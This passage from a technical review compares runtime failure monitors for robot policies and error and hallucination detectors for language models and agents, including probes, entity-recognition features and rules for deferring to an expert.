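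The other score, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations and actions from successful runs. Their outputs match where the training data were plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the size of the difference measures novelty.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a camera that shifted by 10 cm partway through, and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. The best score in each test had a balanced accuracy that averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Those averages overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results. The flow-based density ranked first in more than half of the 16 simulated comparisons, and it usually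 raised alarms before a successful rollout would have ended.

The alarms often coincided with visible events. In the peg task, the score jumped when the gripper lost hold of the square, and in another task, when a hammer slipped as one arm passed it to the other. Both alarms came only once the robot had lost its grip. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

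FAIL-Detect did worse when the real robot started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most scores flagged nearly every rollout in some tests, including the successes. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new setting, but this requires collecting those rollouts first. They also suggest that many of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. This may be reasonable for a badly folded towel, but it changes the definition of failure to suit the score.

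### Erratic actions and stalled progress

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, mainly checks what the policy does. It is for generative policies, which turn random noise into a planned sequence of actions and can produce a different plan each time. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight, and then plan again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, so a monitor can compare them.

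A new plan may differ from the previous one only because the policy has several good options. Sentinel therefore samples many plans at each step, measures the statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the time steps they share, and keeps a running total of these distances during the rollout. The total, which Agia and colleagues call STAC, grows quickly when a policy keeps changing its plans.

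STAC cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, for example one that stands still or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks it whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o, one such model, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept that delay because a stalled robot is less urgent than one that is about to knock something over. Sentinel raises an alarm when either STAC or the vision-language model does.

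The table shows results for the box-closing task with unfamiliar box sizes.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty in the policy's own features | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Novelty in features from CLIP | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Vision-language model | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

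The novelty monitors gave the earliest warnings, but only because they flagged every rollout. The same kind of monitor did well on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block of unfamiliar size, where unfamiliar states coincided with failure.

In tests where most failures came from lack of progress, STAC caught 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them.

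STAC did less well in tests by another group, Xu and colleagues. It usually gave its warning after a successful rollout would have ended, and it took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the flow-based density.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay to the running total. Suppose a normal step adds 1 to the total, successful rollouts end after about 40 steps, and the threshold is 45. A failed rollout that continues to a 100-step limit will cross the threshold at step 46 even if none of its steps was unusual, in which case the monitor has detected only that the robot is taking too long.

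### Requiring novelty and uncertainty together

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, adds up scores over a short window of recent steps instead of the whole rollout. It raises an alarm only when two sums are too high at the same step:

$$\text{alarm at } t \iff \eta_O(t) > \gamma_{O,t} \;\text{ and }\; \eta_A(t) > \gamma_{A,t}$$

The sum η_O measures how unfamiliar the observations in a recent window were, using random network distillation on the policy's own features. Summing over the window reduces the effect of a single odd frame. For example, a normal frame might score 1, with a window of five frames and an alarm threshold of 8. One strange frame with a score of 3 would then give a sum of 7 and no alarm, while three such frames would give 11 and trigger it.

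The sum η_A measures uncertainty about what to do. At each step, FIPER samples many plans, sorts the planned positions into bins and computes their entropy. Suppose half the plans put the gripper 10 cm left of a post and half 10 cm right of it. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If the positions are instead spread evenly over 16 bins between those two points, the variance falls to about 33 cm² and the entropy rises to 4 bits. Judged by variance, the first policy would seem more uncertain.

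Requiring both conditions is meant to prevent false alarms when the policy succeeds with clear actions in an unfamiliar scene, or succeeds in a familiar scene where the demonstrations briefly disagree. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm when either condition holds. The table shows averages over five tasks, three simulated and two real, and gives the time of warning as a share of the maximum rollout length.

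| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

FIPER's main results use a separate threshold for each step. Each threshold limits false alarms at its own step, but the chance of a false alarm adds up over a rollout, so there is no guarantee for the rollout as a whole. The conformal band covers the whole rollout and wrongly flags fewer than half as many successful rollouts, but it misses more than a quarter of the failures. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and window length based on results from these same tasks, so performance on a new task might be lower.

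It is also unclear how much the novelty condition contributes. Action entropy alone had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 78% for the full rule. Nearly all the gain came from the real tasks, where accuracy rose from 82% to 85% for folding a rope and from 80% to 96% for pushing a chair. On the simulated tasks, the difference was at most one percentage point.

The rule misses a failure when either of its conditions is not met. The novelty score stays low when a grasp slips in an ordinary scene and the camera cannot see it, and the entropy stays low when a policy confidently follows a learned shortcut in a changed scene.

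### Disturbing the policy's own parameters

Lee and Har point out that sampling several plans from one policy mostly shows how many ways there are to do a task. They argue that under distribution shift, a monitor should also measure epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble would provide that measure, but training and storing several copies requires a lot of compute and memory for a vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

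Lee and Har instead make slightly altered copies of one finished policy. They change selected weight matrices W₀ by adding random noise:

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\, A^{(k)} B^{(k)\top}$$

Here d is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow random matrices, which take far less memory than a full matrix of noise. The original policy and four altered copies receive the same observation and starting noise, but only the original controls the robot. The score is the variance across their planned actions, averaged over the five most recent plans.

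The tests used 500 rollouts for each of 12 kinds of shift, in which objects moved, changed appearance or stood in a new environment. The altered copies detected failures with an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 84% for FIPER's action entropy and 81% for the variance between ordinary samples. Two novelty scores did worse, with random network distillation averaging 74% and the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features averaging 63%.

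The novelty scores also varied much more from one shift to another. When objects changed appearance, random network distillation reached 97% on tasks about spatial arrangement but only 54% on a set of long, varied tasks, a weakness that testing on the spatial tasks alone would not have revealed.

Lee and Har trained a policy to put a green cup in a box and tested it on a real robot with a black cup. Random network distillation, a measure of novelty, detected the failures with an AUROC of 95%, compared with 86% for the altered copies. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely associated with failure when a robot has a single, tightly constrained task. The test had only 50 rollouts, 20 of them failures.

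The altered copies need no training, but their strength σ must be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 40%, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the real-robot value using ten failed rollouts, so in practice the method needs a few failures to tune on.

### One detector trained on failures from many tasks

Novelty is harder to rely on with generalist policies, because people will regularly give them tasks outside the training data. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones, so a monitor that treated every new task as a failure would stop many successful rollouts.

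SAFE is an error predictor for policies, similar to those researchers train for classifiers. It takes the feature vector from the policy's last layer as input and learns from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks. Gu and colleagues noticed that features from failing rollouts tended to gather in one region, whatever the task. In one rollout, the features stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

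They tried two small networks. One scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other, an LSTM, carries a memory from step to step. Each rollout has only one label, so training pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. If the robot drops the pot at step 60, the 59 steps before it also count as examples of failure. This can teach the detector to recognise early signs of trouble, but if there were no early signs, it only adds noise to the training labels.

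The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for detecting failures over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The unseen tasks were not in the detector's training data.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, step by step | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Flow-based density | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 |
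| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Variance between sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |

Flow-based density and random network distillation, which performed best in Xu and colleagues' single-task tests, lost almost nine points on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues conclude that both methods overfit to the training tasks. SAFE lost three to five points. The variance between sampled actions lost almost nothing, probably because it wasn't fitted to particular tasks.

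Gu and colleagues computed each rival score as an input's distance from past successful rollouts minus its distance from past failed ones, so these were not pure novelty scores. A lack of failure data therefore cannot explain the drop on unseen tasks.

SAFE's lead also depended on the policy. On unseen tasks, STAC did slightly better than SAFE with one policy (85.3% against 84.5%), and the variance of the gripper commands did slightly better with another (75.2% against 73.3%). The largest gap in SAFE's favour, 84.8% against 74.7%, came from a benchmark with only one unseen task for each of two robots.

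SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, while methods that sample several actions slow a large policy down. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. For the real-robot test, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts on each of 13 tasks, 780 in all. The alarm threshold is set from successful rollouts on seen tasks, so the false-alarm guarantee does not extend to new tasks.

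### Task failure as the target

In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) label a rollout positive if the task failed and negative if it succeeded, regardless of how the scene looked. They explicitly reject visual novelty as the detection target because an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene on its own, and because rollouts in ordinary scenes often fail through slipping contacts, blocked views or accumulated control errors.

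Their policy assigns an energy to each possible plan, with higher values for better plans. (The energy score for classifiers has the opposite sign.) The policy starts from random noise and improves the plan in ten steps, each of which moves it uphill. Training fixes how much energy a plan should still have to gain at each point between the noise and the final plan. The monitor measures how far the actual climb departs from this:

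$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat x) - E(x_k)}{\lVert \hat x - x_0\rVert^2} - C(\tau_k)\right|$$

In this formula, x₀ is the starting noise, x_k the plan after k steps, x̂ the final plan and K the number of steps. τ_k measures how far along the way x_k lies, and C(τ_k) is the gain that should remain, per unit of squared distance. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, 1.6 units should remain at the halfway point. If only 0.7 remain, that step contributes 0.9 to the average. The final energy is a poor signal on its own, with an AUROC between 52% and 65%, because normal energy levels differ from scene to scene.

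The comparison method was Diff-DAgger, which adds noise to the policy's own plan and measures how badly the policy predicts how to remove it. The tests pooled rollouts from a standard benchmark and seven altered versions of it.

| Policy | Monitor | AUROC | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (π₀) | Diff-DAgger | 84.3% | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| EqC | Diff-DAgger | 88.9% | 72.8% | 8.8% |
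| EqC | Energy mismatch | 92.4% | 77.9% | 8.5% |

More than half of the eight-point gap between the top and bottom rows comes from replacing the policy. With the EqC policy in both cases, the energy mismatch improves AUROC by 3.6 points and catches five more failures in every hundred. None of the monitors in this comparison measures observation novelty, so Zhang and colleagues support their argument against novelty with reasoning, not a test.

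EqC learns its signal from successful demonstrations and uses failed rollouts only to choose its alarm settings. Zhang and colleagues set these on 1,203 labelled rollouts, a tenth of the total. For the results in the table, the alarm went off only after the score had stayed above the threshold for 11 consecutive plans. The AUROC was 88.8% when three consecutive plans were required and 93.0% when 13 were. Like FIPER's window, this requirement filters out brief disturbances from which the policy recovers.

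### Early warnings against false alarms

The methods differ in the failure data they need, and none is clearly best on both speed and false alarms. The table reports results from each study's own tests, so they are only roughly comparable and don't rank the methods.

| Monitor | Use of failed rollouts | Accuracy | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | None | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation (best score per test) | Before a successful rollout would end |
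| Sentinel, pushing a chair | None | Catches 100%, flags 10% of successes | 9.6 s |
| FIPER | None | Catches 91%, flags 35% of successes | 30% of the longest allowed rollout |
| Altered copies | A few, to set the strength | Balanced accuracy 76% | 56% of the rollout |
| EqC | To set the alarm | Catches 78%, flags 8.5% of successes | With 45.5% of the time limit left |
| SAFE | For training | AUROC 78% on unseen tasks | Varies with the threshold |

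Detection times are especially hard to compare. Römer and colleagues average over caught failures only, which can make a monitor look fast if it catches only the obvious cases. Gu and colleagues count a missed failure as if the warning had come at the very end.

Detection time alone is a poor measure, because a monitor that flags every rollout at the first step has a perfect detection time. Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy, which works like balanced accuracy except that a failure caught after a share s of the allowed time counts as 1 − s instead of 1. A monitor that flags everything immediately scores 50%, as does one that classifies every rollout correctly but only at the last step. FIPER scored 65%, and the baselines from earlier work scored between 56% and 60%.

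How early a warning needs to come depends on the failure. A robot that stalls in front of a chair can wait 20 seconds for help, but a warning half a second after a glass leaves the gripper comes too late. Gu and colleagues hand-labeled the moment when each failed rollout went wrong or needed intervention. They report that SAFE can detect failures early in a rollout, potentially before that moment. In several of their examples, though, the alarm came after the robot had missed its grasp or the object had slipped out of the gripper. A monitor that uses only observations and planned actions cannot forecast a slip if neither shows any sign of it beforehand.

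## Familiarity and error in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far and its action is the next piece of text, so answers and tool calls, such as running a search or editing a file, are actions. The failure label is easy to apply to these actions, but unfamiliarity is harder to define. Anyone can compare a new photograph with the training images of CIFAR-10, whereas developers train large language models on much of the public internet and often don't release the data. Even with the data, it would be hard to say how familiar a question about a minor footballer is, because it would consist of ordinary words and one name that might occur three times in the whole corpus. Researchers therefore measure familiarity indirectly, using the probability that the model gives to a text, the distance between the text's features and those of some reference texts,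 or the number of people who look up the subject.

### Text probability and distance

The boundary is clearer for a model fine-tuned for one job, because the fine-tuning data has a known source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit, forum threads and casual dialogues.

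The counterpart of the softmax baseline is perplexity, which depends on the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. For an input x and an output of T tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and 10 if every token has a probability of 1/10. It was a poor sign of novelty. It picked out CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance, because the model's summaries of them had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The model's entire summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". Stock sentences like that are easy to predict, which may partly explain the low perplexity.

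The other signal averages the model's last-layer features over the summary and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the features of real BBC summaries. It then subtracts the distance to the features of the model's own summaries of general web pages. A summary at distance 120 from the BBC set and 90 from the web set scores +30 and counts as unfamiliar, while one at distances 120 and 150 scores −30. This relative distance detected all five other sources with an AUROC of about 96% or more.

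To test whether the signals also predict bad outputs, Ren and colleagues had people rate one model's summaries from 1 to 5 and used an automatic quality measure to score a second model's translations. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each signal and quality. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

| Signal | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
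|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Relative distance | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Among BBC articles, the distance had almost no relation to quality. For summaries, it was a better signal than perplexity only in a mixture where three of the four sources were unfamiliar. Perplexity was more informative on the BBC articles, but its correlation with quality fell to 0.07 on the dialogues. Because the two signals fail on different inputs, Ren and colleagues add their percentile ranks and withhold the outputs with the highest totals, a method they call selective generation. For example, an output at the 80th percentile of perplexity and the 30th of distance scores 110. At nearly every refusal rate, the outputs kept by the combined score were better than those kept by either signal alone.

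Legal texts were an exception among the translations. They came from a different source than the training data, but the distance measure scored them as slightly more familiar than the familiar test set (AUROC 39%). The model also translated them well, so failing to flag them as unfamiliar did no harm.

### Popular and obscure subjects

General-purpose models have no single source to measure distance from, so researchers use popularity instead. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) turned entries from Wikidata, an online database of facts, into 14,000 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and measured each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity for nearly every type of question. Questions about which country something is in were an exception, because models could often guess the answer from the name. On the 4,000 least popular questions,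 a 6-billion-parameter model, a 20-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 all scored between 15% and 19%, so larger models gained mostly on popular subjects.

Popularity was also useful for deciding when to look up a Wikipedia passage. Looking one up helped on obscure subjects but sometimes led the large models to wrong answers on popular ones. Doing so only when popularity was below a threshold raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

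Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects, but apparently for a different reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model can usually answer four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact's subject instead of its object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking (intermediate reasoning before the answer) they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. For such models, popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding, but often by more than 25 in recall.

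A rare fact is therefore seldom new to these models, at least if Wikipedia contains it. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. So the same model can fail on a question with thinking turned off and answer it correctly with thinking turned on. The question and the training data are the same in both cases, so no measure of the question's familiarity can predict both outcomes.

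Some models do not make fewer errors on more popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 subjects from each of three popularity levels, measured by the number of Wikidata entries about each subject. From the least to the most popular level, DeepSeek V3.2's recall, the share of the facts about a subject that it gave, rose from 35% to 47%, and its precision, the share of its statements that were right, rose from 37% to 48%. GPT-5.4's recall also rose, from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with popularity.

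### Familiar names that switch off a refusal

A familiar subject can cause an error through the mechanism that decides whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's features as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept.

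"Do I Know This Entity?" tested a language model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The paper then compared how often each direction in the model's activations was active on known and on unknown names. A few directions separated the two groups for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

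To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of one direction to the model's features at the name, and asked 100 questions about unknown names. Three interventions on the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model had these effects:

- Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly every question. It also made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player.
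- Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.
- Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. Asked about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the model then invented an answer instead of declining.

The effects were weaker in two larger models. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name, and later layers use that attention to retrieve facts about the named entity.

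Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how internal features influence one another, then tested those links by strengthening or weakening features. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave evasive answers such as "Hypothetical".

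The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though recognizing his name did not mean the model could name one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the known-name features enough, the model declined to answer.

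The evidence for this account has gaps. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be far stronger than normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how common such errors are. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together, or give a random city for someone it has no facts about. To separate these two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated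 otherwise. The table shows the answers of Llama 3 8B to questions about subjects with few and many Wikipedia page views.

| Subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The total error rate falls from 95% to 48% as popularity rises, so popularity is a useful predictor. But associated errors, in which the model depends on the name as strongly as it does in correct answers, grow from about 1% of all errors to 29%, and they are harder to detect. Detectors based on internal features or confidence had an AUROC of 48% to 69% on associated errors, compared with 86% to 93% on unassociated ones. Refusal training taught the model to refuse on 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Some of this follows from defining associated errors by their similarity to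 correct answers.

### Probes for correctness and their transfer

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden activations, and researchers can train one on the model's past mistakes, like the error predictors for image classifiers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activation h at the last token of a question, before the model has written anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, μ_true, and incorrectly, μ_false. With w = μ_true − μ_false and μ halfway between the two averages, the score is

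$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If the averages are (3, 0) and (1, 0), an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The score depends only on the activation's position along the line through the averages, and this one lies slightly on the correct side of the midpoint.

The probe was trained on general trivia and tested on other subjects. One comparison method, the text classifier, predicts errors from the wording of the question alone, using features from a separate model. The other asks the model being tested to state its confidence. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a correct answer, averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

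| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training subject) | 78% | 81% | 57% |
| Birth years of notable people | 75% | 66% | 58% |
| Countries of cities | 84% | 68% | 63% |
| Simple arithmetic | 83% | 44% | 61% |
| Olympic medals | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| Mathematical word problems | 56% | 57% | 54% |

The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia but lost most of its advantage over chance on other subjects. It had probably learned which trivia topics are hard. The probe transferred well to other facts and to simple sums, and 160 training questions were enough for robust results. The probe was barely better than chance on word problems, where success depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations. Probes trained on one narrow subject transferred less reliably, and their directions were mostly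 at right angles to one another, which suggests each had learned cues specific to its own questions.

When a model reasons at length, it is harder to predict before it answers whether the answer will be correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that, in one test with GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 64% and a small neural network reached 76%. But when the task was to predict the model's success rate on a question, the network lost more accuracy at high reasoning settings than the linear probe did.

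Hidden activations may also add little to the information in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a combination of all the output-side signals available when the model answers. AUROC rose by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the answer's text matched or beat hidden-state probes, and that rule-of-thumb labels for correctness can create a spurious probe signal that still passes transfer tests.

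The paper then introduced a task in which the wording of an answer gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe had an AUROC of 70%, compared with 59% for the model's own output preference, so the activations contained some information that the output didn't reflect. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out steps, the figures were 58% and 54%.

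Much of what a probe detects may be the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, hidden states early in the reasoning add little to predicting whether an answer is right once difficulty is taken into account. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Tool calls and long tasks

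Difficulty matters even more when a model acts as an agent and takes many steps. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to flag wrong tools and malformed parameters in single tool calls, with up to 86.4% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of bad calls, since a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate if one call in ten were bad.

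In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, after each of an agent's first six rounds, whether it would fail the whole task. They stopped attempts that seemed likely to fail. The agents were small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded could run to the end. Stopping attempts early saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment.

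Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, question what failure predictors detect. Suppose an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each and solves the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the attempts themselves assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 90%. Within either task, its AUROC is 50% because every attempt gets the same score. A novelty score computed from the task description also can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

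In the benchmarks studied, more than 99.9% of such pairs compare different tasks or different models. A predictor using only the model's failure rate on other attempts at the same task had an AUROC of 89% on one benchmark, and adding a full record of the current attempt raised it to 92%. Within a task, early predictions were close to chance. Hidden-state probes averaged 51% for two coding models with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. On another set of coding attempts, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from 51% after one turn to 60% after ten.

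The results also depended on the agent's strength. Among 17 models on one benchmark, the AUROC within a task was 83% for the weakest and 44% and 49% for the two strongest. So Ruan and colleagues' probes may have found real early signs of failure in their small agents. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks that were not in its training data, but a probe could still detect that a new task is hard.

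Stopping a hard task early saves tokens whatever the signal is, but the distinction affects how best to use them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Choosing tasks by their token use and by another model's success rates solved 162, close to the 173 solved using the true success rates. In a similar test with the other coding model, adding an early-failure monitor to this selection method did not increase the number of tasks solved. Stopping attempts began to help only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 84% to 93%, depending on the budget.

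*Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked three families of uncertainty measures while agents carried out long research tasks, and found that the measures also had limited value for predicting failure before the end. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so uncertainty about the current line may have had little bearing on the final answer.

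## Deciding when to ask for help

Whether a policy should hand over control depends on how likely it is to fail, how likely the mentor (the person or stronger policy that would take over) is to fail, and how much of somebody's time asking would take. A forecast of the policy's own failure is therefore not enough to decide, and a novelty score doesn't measure either chance of failure.

### The deferral rule

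Let p be the policy's chance of error on an input, q the mentor's chance of error, L the loss from an error and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL, and asking has an expected cost of c + qL. The policy should ask when

$$pL > c + qL$$

The policy should ask for help when its chance of error exceeds the mentor's by more than c/L, where c is the penalty for asking and L is the loss from an error. If L is 100 and c is 2, the policy should ask when its chance of error is more than two percentage points higher than the mentor's.

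| Scene | Policy's error | Mentor's error | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice | Novelty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened but easy | 1% | 0% | 1 | 2 | act | ask |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 40% | 39% | 40 | 41 | act | act |
| New situation | 50% | 5% | 50 | 7 | ask | ask |

The last column shows what a policy does if it asks whenever an input is unfamiliar. In the brightened scene it asks needlessly, even though the table assumes a perfect mentor. Over 1,000 such scenes, its requests would incur a total loss of 2,000 and prevent ten errors with a combined loss of 1,000.

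In the ambiguous scene, the novelty rule leads to the better choice only because the mentor is nearly as likely to err as the policy. Suppose instead that the scene is the one with two closed drawers, and the mentor knows which drawer holds the cup and errs 5% of the time. The expected loss is then 7 for asking and still 40 for acting. The scene looks as familiar as before, so the policy doesn't ask.

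Chow's rule also fails on the ambiguous scene. It assumes the mentor never errs, so the policy would ask whenever its own chance of error exceeded 2%, and here it would incur a loss of 41 to avoid a loss of 40. Deciding when to ask therefore requires some idea of how good the mentor is, as well as a good error predictor.

### Learning when the expert is better

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that can either answer or pass the input to an expert. They prove that if asking carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best system defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. Their analysis also allows a penalty for asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring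 as a fixed β, plus α if the expert is wrong. Setting α = 100 and β = 2 gives the rule above.

To learn the choice, they give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and include it in the softmax. For an input with correct class y and expert answer a, the training loss is

$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{I}(a = y)\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where s stands for the softmax outputs. If the expert is wrong, only the first term remains and the classifier trains as usual. If the expert is right, training also pushes up the "defer" output. Suppose an input belongs to one of two classes with probabilities 60% and 40%, and the expert is right 95% of the time. The outputs that minimise the loss are each of these numbers divided by 1.95, which gives 31%, 21% and 49%. "Defer" is the largest, as it should be.

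An alternative is to train a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then defer to the expert when the expert's model is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the classifier then uses capacity on inputs the expert could handle. They compared the two approaches on CIFAR10H, which records about fifty people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Their simulated expert drew its answers from those labels and was right 95.2% of the time. With the joint method, the classifier labeled 52% of the images and the whole system was right on 96.3%. With separate confidence scores, the classifier labeled 79% and the system was right on 95.1%, no better than the expert alone.

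Neither system was penalized for asking, however. The joint method made 1.2 fewer errors per 100 images but sent 28 more images per 100 to the expert. If each request had been penalized more than about 4% as heavily as an error, the system with separate scores would have done better overall, though a joint system trained with that penalty would presumably have asked less often.

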